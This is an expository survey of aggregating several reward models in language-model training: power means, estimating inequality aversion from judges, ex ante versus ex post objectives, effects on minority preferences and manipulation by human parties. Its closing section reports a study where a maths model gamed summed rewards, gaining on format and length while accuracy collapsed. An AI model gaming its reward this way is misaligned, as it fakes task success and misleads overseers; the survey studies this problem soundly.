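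This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\tau\log W_\alpha$ as the hidden score. Choices become more consistent as τ increases from 0, where they are random guesses. Because the formula uses logarithms, multiplying both lists by the same constant doesn't change the choice probabilities.

The method tries a grid of values for α and keeps the one that makes the observed choices most probable. It can also estimate a separate weight for each person, but this takes much more data. In the noise-free version of the problem, the number of comparisons needed to predict new choices grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are unknown.

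Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American food charity, for which earlier researchers had modelled how 18 stakeholders valued each possible recipient of a donation. They fixed a true α, simulated noisy comparisons and checked whether they could recover it. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not what α the charity's staff would want. With a true α of 2.62, predictions were good when there was enough data and little noise, but the estimate of α varied more than it did with a true α of −0.62. The researchers suspect that the fit changes less with α in the upper range, which makes sense because a power mean with a high α is already close to the minimum, so raising α further changes few choices.

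The method also treats the reward models' scores as exact, although they are estimates. Judges who read the responses may react to something the reward models missed, and the fitted parameter will then reflect that reaction as if it were a view about inequality.

### A protocol for pairs of responses

No published study covered here has estimated α from people's judgements of AI responses scored by several reward models, but the surveys suggest how a developer could do this.

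1. **Decide what the scores stand for and show judges what they mean.** People and qualities need separate studies. Cropper and colleagues learned from focus groups that few people thought about how large the risks were, so judges should see example responses at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for each kind of user, much as Cooper and colleagues used descriptions of lives.

2. **Keep the judges' own interests out of it.** In Finland, only 10% of those who would have paid for the transfer supported it, compared with 40% of those who would have received it. The judge should be an outsider or not know which user they will be. The difference between these may be small. In the experiments in *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (2004), choices under individual uncertainty were only slightly more risk-seeking than choices behind a veil of ignorance.

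3. **Choose pairs that separate the candidate values.** Every pair has at least one α at which the preferred response changes, or none if the same response wins throughout. In the five-person example, choosing B over A puts α above 0.53, choosing A over C puts it below 1.34, and choosing C over B puts it above 8. Drawing many responses to each prompt and scoring them for every user gives a large pool from which to pick pairs with changes spread between 0 and about 5. The gaps between users should be as large as those that training will produce, because small gaps invite the calibration problem.

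4. **Ask in two ways.** The table starts from a response that scores 0.9 for one user and 0.3 for another. One question looks for a response with equal scores that is just as good. The other proposes an edit that costs the first user 0.1 and looks for the smallest gain to the second that would justify it.

| α | Equal score that is as good as 0.9 and 0.3 | Smallest gain that justifies the loss of 0.1 |
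|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

The edit question is nearly useless above α = 2, because the gains there are too small for any reward model to measure. Given the Finnish results, the two questions may well give different estimates, in which case the developer should report both instead of averaging them.

5. **Include checks.** Some pairs should have one response that is better for everybody, to find judges who choose equality even when it helps no one. Cropper and colleagues also used comprehension questions, changed the order for some respondents and varied the size of the stakes. People who rushed their survey got twice as many comprehension questions wrong.

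6. **Fit α and test whether one value is enough.** The formula from Pardeshi and colleagues can be fitted to each judge's choices or to everyone's together. Fitting it separately to low-scoring and high-scoring pairs shows whether α is constant. If it rises with the scores, as in the British survey, the Kolm–Pollak rule may predict better, and choices left out of the fit can decide between them.

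7. **Keep the spread.** Judges will differ, and a single summary can mislead: in the American health survey, the median gave 2.8 and the mean without the strict egalitarians gave 0.72. The range across judges and question types is the range of α that the developer should carry into test runs.

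## Averaging within each response or over the whole policy

A value of α fitted to judges' choices determines how to combine one list of scores. A trained model produces many lists, because its policy gives each possible response some probability and people score each response differently. A developer can combine the scores for each response and then average the results, which economists call the ex post method because it looks at how things turn out. Or the developer can average each person's scores over all the responses and then combine those averages. This is the ex ante method, which looks at what each person can expect beforehand. If $u_i(y)$ is person $i$'s score for response $y$, the two objectives are

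$$\text{ex post: }\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[W_\alpha(u_1(y),\dots,u_n(y))\bigr],\qquad \text{ex ante: }\ W_\alpha\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_1(y)],\dots,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_n(y)]\bigr).$$

At α = 0 the two methods give the same value, because we can average over people and responses in either order. At any α above 0 they can favour different policies.

### A coin toss or a compromise

Suppose there are three possible responses. One scores 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, another scores 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and a compromise scores 0.4 for each.

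| Policy | Average scores (Ann, Bob) | Arithmetic mean, either method | Geometric mean or minimum, ex post | Geometric mean or minimum, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ann's favourite | 1, 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between the favourites | 0.5, 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 | **0.5** |
| Always the compromise | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 |

The ex post method chooses the compromise once α is above about 0.24, and the ex ante method chooses the coin toss at every α above 0. They disagree because the compromise is worth less to each person than a 50% chance of their favourite. If it were worth 0.6 to each, both methods would choose it. In the five-person example, where B is a good compromise, the ex ante geometric mean is highest when the policy gives B 14 times in 15 and A otherwise, but this improves on always giving B by less than 0.1%.

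The two methods differ most when no compromise response is available. Suppose four people score one response 1 and another 0, and a fifth person does the reverse. The ex post method always picks the majority's response when α is below 1. When α is 1 or higher, both responses have a combined score of 0, so they tie. The ex ante method picks a lottery between the two responses, with odds of $4^{1/\alpha}$ to 1 in the majority's favour. The lottery selects the majority's response 94% of the time at α = 0.5, 80% at α = 1 and 67% at α = 2. Maximizing the minimum expected score selects each response half the time.

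### Fair chances and unequal results

The case for the coin toss is Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, that a lottery gives two people with equal claims a "fair shake". In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) illustrate it with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally. They point out that the objection applies to more than expected utility theory. A theory that values each outcome without regard to its probability, and then combines those values, cannot rank the lottery above simply giving the kidney to the first patient, because both of the lottery's possible outcomes are exactly as good as that.

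The philosopher John Broome replied that the description of a result should include whether the process was fair. Losing after a fair lottery is then a better result than losing without having had a chance, so an ex post theory can prefer the lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the description matters, but they doubt that this settles how to redescribe the results, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. The reply is also hard to apply to reward models, which score a response from its text and the prompt, so Ann's favourite gets the same scores whether it came from a fair coin toss or from a policy that always favours Ann.

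One objection to the coin toss is that someone still ends up with nothing. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives the example of a climate change that will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without the change. But if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected well-being may be as high as before, and the ex ante method then counts the change as harmless. The coin toss between Ann and Bob has the same problem. However the coin lands, the geometric mean is 0, while the compromise would have given 0.4. Someone with the same values who knew how the coin would land would choose the compromise in both cases.

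Critics also point out that once Ann has won, the chances are no longer equal, which seems to be a reason to toss again. Defenders answer that only the chances before the first toss should count.

The ex post method has a problem too, because it chooses the compromise (0.4) even though Ann and Bob would each expect to do better with the toss (0.5). Harsanyi's premises rule out both problems, but only weighted sums satisfy them, so a developer who wants α above 0 has to accept one problem or the other.

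Fleurbaey favours a version of the ex post method that conflicts with people's preferences less often. It averages the equally distributed equivalent of each result, which here is the power mean itself, not its logarithm or the additive version. In the earlier choice between 0.45 each for certain and a toss that gives both 0.9 or both 0.1, Ann and Bob both prefer the toss. Averaging the sum of logarithms selects the certain option, but averaging the geometric mean selects the toss, by 0.50 to 0.45. In training, the KL penalty makes the policy spread its probability over several responses, so the power mean and its logarithm can lead to different policies even though they rank single responses identically.

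However, this version violates separability, because adding someone who is indifferent can reverse the choice. If Cat joins Ann and Bob and scores every response 1, the average geometric mean is 0.574 for the toss and 0.587 for the certain option, so the choice switches from the toss to the certain option.

### One user many times, or many users once

The fact that the loser gets nothing matters less when each person uses the system often. Suppose Ann and Bob use the same chatbot separately and it can't tell them apart. If Ann asks 100 questions like this one, tossing a coin each time gives her an average of about 0.5, and the chance that she averages less than 0.4 is under 2%. The ex ante averages are then close to what each person actually receives, and the toss is better than the compromise for both of them. This assumes that good responses make up for bad ones, which is reasonable for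 film recommendations but not for drug doses.

Suppose a million people each use the chatbot once, half with Ann's tastes and half with Bob's. The coin toss gives 1 to half of each group and 0 to the other half. Always giving Ann's favourite also leaves half a million people with 0, but all of them share Bob's tastes. The toss is enough if the developer wants to avoid neglecting a group, but the compromise, which the ex post method selects, is better if the developer cares about the worst-served individuals.

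But a response that only Ann reads doesn't harm Bob, even if he would have hated it. The compromise is attractive here only because the chatbot hasn't identified the user, which it could do by asking a question. *When to Ask a Question* models users in two groups with opposed tastes, where each question is as bad for a user as one wrong guess about what they want. Asking more questions lets the system personalise its output and reduces inequality between users. If a question took 0.1 from Ann and Bob each, asking would leave both with 0.9, which is better than either the toss or the compromise.

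Asking people what they prefer can't solve the problem when everyone gets the same text. Bakker and colleagues, for example, wanted one statement for a whole group. The ex post method suits this case because choosing the statement by coin toss would leave the losers with one they reject.

A system that serves the same people repeatedly could also favor them in turn, but it would need to remember who had done well so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, each of which adds one point to a different person's total. If the totals are 10 and 2, a rule that gives more weight to lower totals chooses the action that helps the second person. If they are 2 and 10, it chooses the other action, although nothing else has changed. The researchers therefore let the agent see the running totals, and they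 reward each action by how much it raises the combined value of those totals.

Siddique and colleagues say they aim to maximise the combined value of people's average totals, which is the ex ante objective. However, their rewards add up to the combined value of the totals in one run, so training on them maximises the average of that value over runs. If a run contains only one response, this is the ex post method and the coin toss scores 0. If a run contains many responses, the training rewards taking turns, which gives each person a fair share within every run, not only on average.

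The ex ante method can be a weak requirement when people are interchangeable. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study systems such as a taxi platform that allocates trips to drivers. They prove that if the drivers are alike, maximising a fair combination of their expected rewards is equivalent to maximising the average reward while favouring no particular driver. Randomly swapping the drivers' roles equalises their expected rewards without changing the average, so the value of α makes no difference. A platform could therefore satisfy this objective while giving a few drivers all the best trips, as long as it chose those drivers by lottery.

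### Training on a combined score

The ex post method is easy to train with. The power mean of a response's scores is a single number, so a developer can use it as the reward in any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as *GTAlign* does with its geometric mean.

Bakker and colleagues also combined the scores for each response, but only to choose between finished statements, so they could change α without retraining the model. Reinforcement learning requires another training run for each new value of α. While collecting training data, Bakker and colleagues drew α at random from a wide distribution so that the reward model would be trained on statements chosen under many values of α.

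### Training on people's averages

The ex ante method can't be reduced to maximizing the average of a fixed reward for each response. In the coin-toss example, such a reward would have to give the fair toss the highest possible average. The toss's average is halfway between the rewards of the two favourites, so both favourites would have to earn that same reward. Always giving Ann's favourite would then be just as good as the toss, but that policy's ex ante geometric mean is 0.

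The reward therefore has to change as the policy does. Let $V_i$ be person $i$'s average score under the current policy. The power mean weights these averages just as it weights single scores, so at each step the developer can train on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights proportional to $V_i^{-\alpha}$, then recalculate the weights. If the policy currently gives Ann's favourite 80% of the time and Bob's 20%, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. At α = 1, Bob's score gets four times the weight of Ann's. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the reward is 0.8 for Bob's favourite, 0.4 for the compromise and 0.2 for Ann's favourite, so training moves the policy towards Bob's favourite. Once the two favourites are equally likely, the weights are equal and both favourites get the same reward.

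*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for the minimum, which puts all the weight on the group with the lowest average reward. In each round, the method finds that group and updates the policy on its reward alone. If the groups aren't known in advance, the method can find them by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on the people assigned to it, and repeating.

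Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, also combine average scores, mainly with the geometric mean (α = 0 in their notation, where α is the exponent). Because they learn the rewards from limited data, they choose the policy whose combined score is highest under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. Their analysis of this method covers only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, which rules out a coin toss. Such a policy can still favour Ann on some prompts and Bob on others, since the averages are taken over all prompts.

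Both papers average over one set of prompts for everybody, which can hide unequal treatment. If Ann asks mostly about cooking and Bob mostly about tax, a policy that gives Bob bad answers on tax and good ones on cooking may score well on average for him, even though most of the answers he receives are bad. A developer who wants the averages to reflect what people receive would have to weight the prompts separately for each person.

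### The projection method

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, break the ex ante problem into a series of ordinary weighted sums. They introduce the power mean as a way to combine the rewards for each response, but their algorithm applies it to average rewards. The developer first chooses a target $c$, which defines a target set containing every list of averages with a power mean of at least $c$. Each round then has four steps:

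1. Find the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, using the current weights.
2. Calculate that policy's average rewards, minus the KL penalty.
3. Average these lists over all the rounds so far.
4. Find the nearest point in the target set, and set the new weights in proportion to how far each average has to move to reach it.

The final policy picks one of the rounds at random and uses that round's policy.

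In the coin-toss example with α = 1, $c$ = 0.5 and no KL penalty, the first round might produce Ann's favourite. The averages are then (1, 0), and the nearest point with a geometric mean of 0.5 is about (1.05, 0.24). Most of the distance is in Bob's score, so the new weights are roughly 0.18 for Ann and 0.82 for Bob. The second round then produces Bob's favourite, which brings the averages over both rounds to (0.5, 0.5). This point is in the target set, and picking one of the two rounds at random gives the fair coin toss.

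If the target $c$ is lower than what the policy could achieve, the method can stop too early. If $c$ is too high, the method finds the policy closest to the target set, which may not be the one with the highest power mean.

In practice, Xiong and Singh avoid retraining in every round by training one model for each reward and multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. They also average the weights over the rounds instead of picking a round at random. They ran seven rounds with a 7-billion-parameter language model and estimated the averages from 100 samples.

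With α = 0.5 and equal importance for harmlessness and helpfulness, the method finished 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for a combination with fixed weights and 1.314 for a model trained on the power mean of each response's rewards. For harmlessness and humour, it was barely closer than the fixed weights (0.720 against 0.723). The per-response model's much larger distance is weak evidence against the ex post method, because that model was trained for a different objective. Its training also had to treat every negative reward as 0, which gave it no signal for improving those rewards.

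These experiments also combine qualities, for which the ex ante method is a poor fit. A model that gives helpful but harmful answers half the time and harmless but useless ones the other half can have good averages for both qualities without ever giving a good answer. Two people can take turns getting what they want, but each answer has to be both helpful and harmless. When qualities are worth little without each other, the developer should combine their scores within each response.

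A developer may also want to compare several values of α before choosing one. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes how to build a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. People can then choose between the policies by how they behave, without first agreeing on a value of α.

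## What each choice does to minority preferences

A developer needs a separate score for each person or group to combine scores with any value of α. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons doesn't produce these separate scores, and it can remove most of a minority's influence before the developer even considers α.

### What pooling removes

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the loss with three responses, X, Y and Z. Half of a population gives them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the first half prefer X to Y 62% of the time and people in the second half 38% of the time, so the pooled comparisons split evenly, as they do for the other two pairs. A reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore gives all three responses the same score, and which one comes first depends on chance variation in the sample. If it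 is X or Z, half the population gets a reward of 0.

With a separate reward model for each half, the geometric mean and the minimum are both ½ for Y and 0 for the others, so both rules pick the compromise. The arithmetic mean is ½ for all three responses, so it doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the pooled model. Selecting Y requires separate scores and an α above 0. Zhong and colleagues also propose a method for parties whose preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no score can represent. It averages the parties' margins of preference for each pair of responses, then finds a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats. Here every averaged margin is zero, so this method doesn't single out Y either.

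When the groups are unequal in size, the pooled model fits the larger group's preferences better. Chakraborty and colleagues showed this in the 2024 paper that introduced MaxMin-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes, trained a single reward model on everyone's choices, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
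|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a ratio of 2 to 1 was already enough to make the model useless for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a minimum distance between the pooled rewards and a group's own rewards. This minimum rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

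They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to maximise the lower of the two groups' average rewards, and compared it with models trained on pooled rewards. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 50 prompts against the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, the pooled-reward models from the 10 to 1 data won only 45% to 46% of these comparisons by the minority's standards, while the MaxMin models won 56% to 60%. By the majority's standards, both kinds of model won between 54% and 58%.

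Much of this gain can be achieved by balancing the groups in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence for the minimum than it appears. Pooled models trained on equal numbers from each group won 52% to 54% by the same group's standards, which closes about half of the gap in one case and more than 70% in the other two. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the rest of the gap could be noise. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of having two reward models, because every comparison model used pooled rewards.

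Balancing the data is not always enough. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes, where half of the parties in each cluster supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. They pooled the data in two ways, weighting either every comparison or every party equally. Both remained well below the best achievable geometric mean as the data grew from 150 comparisons per party to 3,000. Separate reward models for each party improved steadily over the same range, and a method that also shared information between the parties did best throughout. The simulated rewards had exactly the structure that this method assumes, so its lead over separate models may be smaller on real data.

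Raters disagree often enough for the choice to matter. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses for toxicity and four other qualities. People who saw the same response gave it different ratings about 85% of the time. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Training models on every individual rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the majority rating for each response. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many labels, which may explain part of the difference. The 53% figure is also based on toxicity scores from another language model, not on how satisfied the outvoted raters were.

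Once a developer has separate rewards, is a higher α more demanding of data? In theory, hardly. Zhong and colleagues bound how far a policy chosen from estimated rewards can fall short of the best one. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $M$ is the number of parties, $n$ the number of comparisons from the party that supplied fewest, $d$ the number of features of a response, $r$ the number of underlying dimensions on which the parties' tastes differ, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The expression is the same for the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. Under all three rules, halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

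The factor $C^*$ can still differ between rules because it measures how well the data cover the best policy's responses, and the best policy depends on the rule. If annotators mostly compared responses that one side loves and the other hates, the data will contain little information about the compromises that a higher α favours. Zhong and colleagues also add a constant to every reward to keep all the averages positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant can change which policy is best.

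### Experiments that change the rule

Bakker and colleagues tested α directly on people. They chose among the drafted statements with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum, and asked each group's members how strongly they agreed with the results. Each rule's choices should have scored highest on that rule's own measure, so the statements chosen by the minimum should have had the highest minimum rating. None of the rules had the expected advantage. The only difference that was clearly larger than chance was the opposite of the prediction, with statements chosen by the arithmetic mean having a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum. The paper gives no sample size for this comparison, so we can't tell how large an effect it might have missed.

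There are several likely reasons. In the main evaluation, all members of a group were on the same side of the issue about half the time before seeing any statement. If everyone ranks the drafts alike, every α selects the same one. The choice was also limited to 16 drafts from a model that was trained to write consensus statements and given the members' opinions. These drafts may seldom have included one like Response A in the five-person example, which pleases four people and appals the fifth. Bakker and colleagues suspect something similar, since choosing by the arithmetic mean had already raised the lowest ratings. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the statement chosen by the mean in 41% of cases, compared with 32% for a single unselected draft.

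The reversed result could also come from how the reward model was trained. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its scores have no common zero across people. This doesn't affect which statement the arithmetic mean chooses, but the minimum depends on whoever has the lowest predicted score, and the training doesn't ensure that this is the least satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

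In the same project, the researchers secretly omitted some members' opinions when drafting statements. Those members agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Changing which opinions the model was given had a larger effect than changing how the researchers combined the scores.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes later experiments that applied different rules during training. They used survey answers from many countries and treated each country as a group. "Federated" means that each group's data stay on its own computers and only its scores go to the central server. The language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, had to predict how people would answer a survey question, giving either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options.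 Each country then scored the prediction by how close it came to that country's answers. The researchers trained the model on the minimum, the maximum or the average of these scores, or on a version with adaptive weights that favour countries with low scores so far.

Most of the differences were tiny. When the model predicted probabilities and the reward was a measure of distance from the true answers, the average distance was 0.05 and the worst-off country's was 0.06 under the minimum, the average and the adaptive weights alike. Training on the maximum cut the average distance to 0.03 and raised the worst-off country's to 0.07. For rankings, with a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for putting options in the right places, the worst-off country got 0.47 under the average, 0.45 under the adaptive weights and 0.44 under the minimum. (The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive method's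 score for the worst-off country, but its table lists that figure as the average across countries.)

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), by the same team, tests a revised version of the adaptive method on three small models. The table shows its results, with the average score across countries first and the worst-off country's score second.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
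|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Gemma | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Probabilities, Llama | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Probabilities, Qwen | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Rankings, Gemma | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Rankings, Llama | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Rankings, Qwen | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

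Training on the minimum helped the worst-off country in all three ranking runs, but for probabilities it made almost no difference to Gemma or Llama. Neither the minimum nor the average fully reversed the loss from an earlier stage of Gemma's training. Its rankings scored 0.434 for the worst-off country before any training and 0.329 after fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question. Reward training then raised the score to 0.359 with the average and 0.420 with the minimum.

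The adaptive weights did best in every row, though not in every test on a second survey of American demographic groups. They have no α to set, but their formula still fixes a degree of inequality aversion. A group whose past scores have a running average of $h$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-h/0.1}$, as it would under the Kolm–Pollak rule with λ = 10. A country averaging 0.80 gets 1.65 times the weight of one averaging 0.85, and a power mean would need an α of about 8 to produce the same ratio. The method is therefore strongly inequality-averse until the groups' scores are almost equal, when it switches to a plain average. Some of its lead may come from using each group's average over many responses, whereas the minimum in these experiments applies to each response separately.

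In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the same family of averages at an earlier stage, when a developer decides whose preferences to ask about. Human labels are expensive, so a developer might collect them for 20% of the comparisons and let an AI model predict the rest. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues scored each person by the accuracy of the labels that would represent them in training, combined the scores, and chose the questions that would raise the combined score most. They used simulated people from four regions and picked a random tenth as a priority group.

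Raising α from 0 to 6 (changing the exponent from 1 to −5) improved label accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of people by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Doubling the priority group's weight at α = 0 improved that group's labels by 9 to 10 points and used more than a third of the budget on that group.

The weights show why α had so little effect. In the African data, the initial scores averaged 0.82 overall and 0.77 for the worst-represented tenth. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every score before applying the formula, which turns these into 1.32 and 1.27. Their ratio is 1.04, and raising it to the sixth power gives 1.25. So an α that sounds extreme gave the worst-represented people 25% more weight, compared with 100% more for the priority group.

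α had a larger effect when the priority group had double weight. At α = 0, the group's scores rose almost to the maximum before other people's scores were improved. Raising α to 6 reduced the value of improving the group's scores further, so some questions went to other people instead, and the worst-represented tenth gained 1.2 to 1.5 points. Little of this effect remained after training, however. The researchers trained language models in two regions on the labels from four combinations of α and group weight, and no measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by more than 0.13 points across these combinations.

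### Counting people or counting parties

A group's weight and its score affect its influence in different ways. If $w_i$ is the weight of party $i$ and the weights add up to 1, the power mean becomes

$$W_\alpha=\left(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

and a small gain to party $i$ counts in proportion to $w_i\,u_i^{-\alpha}$. The weight $w_i$ stays the same whether the party is doing well or badly. The other factor depends on its score, so a high α helps a minority only while it is worse off than others, and reduces its influence when it is better off.

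Suppose a minority makes up 10% of users. A developer could count each user equally, which gives the minority a weight of 0.1, or treat the majority and the minority as two equal parties, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The table shows which response wins at each weight, using the scores from the five-person example. The middle column is the original example, where one of the five people is in the minority.

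| Rule | One person in ten | One person in five | One party in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A | A | B |
| Geometric mean | A | B | B |
| Power mean at α = 2 | B | B | B |
| Minimum | C | C | C |

The preferences are the same in every column. Counting the minority as one party in two instead of one person in ten multiplies its weight relative to the majority's by nine. At Response A, where the majority's score is also nine times the minority's, raising α by 1 has the same effect on the marginal weights. At B, where the scores are closer, the same effect requires raising α by about 3.5. At C, everyone has the same score, so no value of α can substitute for a group weight. Two developers who both report using the geometric mean may therefore treat the same minority very differently.

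The weights matter less as α rises, and under the minimum they don't matter at all, provided none is zero. Ding and colleagues prove a version of this for their budget problem. If only one allocation of the budget gives the worst-represented person the best possible score, that allocation is optimal at a high enough α, whatever the group weights are. They also prove that group weights can protect a minority without inequality aversion. If the budget is large enough to guarantee every group some minimum average score, there are weights for which the best allocation at α = 0 meets all the guarantees.

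The results can also depend on how people are divided into parties. Suppose the majority and the minority start as two equally weighted parties, and the majority then splits into several parties with identical scores. A overtakes B under the arithmetic mean once there are three majority parties, under the geometric mean once there are eight, and at α = 2 once there are 34. Under the minimum, A never overtakes B. A developer can prevent the problem by weighting parties by membership, but small groups then lose their equal weight.

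Merging people into groups is riskier for rules with a high α. Suppose ten people, one of them a minority member, form two parties of five, and each party's score is the average of its members' scores. For Response A, the party with the minority member scores 0.74 and the other scores 0.90. For B, the scores are 0.68 and 0.75, and for C both are 0.50. The minimum across parties now selects A, the minority member's least favourite response, because that member's score of 0.10 is averaged with four higher ones. Merging doesn't affect the arithmetic mean if parties are weighted by size. The minimum can protect only groups that someone has identified, which is a practical limit for methods that find groups automatically. In their larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues set their algorithm to find two groups. If the population had three, at least one reward model would have to represent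 people with different preferences.

### Vetoes, neglect and false reports

The minimum could let one hostile or extreme party dictate the ranking, which goes beyond critics' worry that such a party could block everything. If a sixth party that dislikes everything joins the five-person example and scores A, B and C at 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, its scores are always the lowest. The minimum then ranks the responses exactly as this party does and chooses A.

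Other rules with α of 1 or more are vulnerable to a weaker version of this, since a single 0 makes the combined score 0. Below α = 1, a single 0 lowers the combined score but doesn't make it 0. If four parties out of five score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 0, the combined score is 0.80 at α = 0 and 0.64 at α = 0.5.

Range scaling helps by removing any advantage from disliking everything, but it also lets every party block its least favourite response. Adding a constant to the scores has a milder effect. Ding and colleagues' formula adds 0.5 to scores between 0 and 1, so no resulting score can be more than three times another. At α = 1, this means that no party's marginal weight can be more than three times that of an equally weighted party. The constant also reduces the protection for parties that are badly off, because the formula can't distinguish them from parties that are only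 hard to please. If a party wants something nobody should get, the developer has to deal with that before choosing α. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, assume that someone has already decided who the parties are and which preferences are admissible.

Srewa and colleagues make the opposite objection to the minimum, that it discards the rewards of every group except the worst-off and that learning may stall once that group has improved. In their Llama ranking results, training on the minimum instead of the average raised the worst-off country's score by 0.014 but lowered the average score by 0.075.

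A defender of the minimum can point out that the lowest group can change between rounds of MaxMin-RLHF, so several groups can get attention in turn, and that the majorities in those experiments did not suffer. A large finite α also reduces the neglect, but only slightly. At Response B with α = 5, each majority member has about 4% of the minority member's marginal weight, and the four together have 17%, compared with none under the minimum.

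Parties can also gain by misreporting what they want. The table shows how one person in the five-person example could do this if each person reported their own scores between 0 and 1 and the other four were honest.

| Rule | Honest winner | Who can gain | False report | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A | Minority member | 0 for A, 1 for B | B |
| Geometric mean | B | Minority member | 0.01 for A and B, 1 for C | C |
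| Geometric mean | B | Any majority member | 0.38 for B | A |
| Minimum | C | Any majority member | 0.05 for B and C | A |

Under the arithmetic mean, the majority already gets its favourite response, so only the minority member has a reason to lie. Under the minimum, the minority member gets its favourite, but any one of the four majority members can change the result to the response the minority member likes least by claiming to be even worse off. A rule that gives extra weight to low scores gives everyone a reason to report low scores, which may hurt the people it was meant to protect.

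No choice of α removes the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people can have any preferences over three or more options, and each option can win, then every rule that selects a single winner without using chance is either a dictatorship or open to this kind of manipulation. For reward models, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kleine Buening and others showing that parties can gain by being dishonest under methods that combine several parties' rewards, including Zhong and colleagues' own. The paper also finds a trade-off between getting truthful answers and achieving high welfare. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees assume honest feedback from parties whose identities the developer knows.

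Collecting comparisons instead of scores makes some of these lies harder, because nobody can declare a low number. But a party can still exaggerate by answering with perfect consistency, which produces a strong preference in the Bradley–Terry model. It can also register under several names, which helps it most under the arithmetic mean. Range scaling limits the exaggeration and checking annotators' identities limits the duplicate registrations, but neither prevents a party from lying about which response it prefers.

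## What each choice does to reward hacking

When reward models measure different qualities of an answer, adding their scores lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. A policy can therefore raise its combined score by improving whichever quality is easiest to improve while getting worse at its main task, even if every reward model scores its own quality correctly. This is a form of reward hacking caused by the aggregation rule.

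### An easy quality can pay for a hard one

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on maths problems. They gave equal weight to three rewards between 0 and 1, for a correct final answer, the required format and an acceptable length, and added them together. Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

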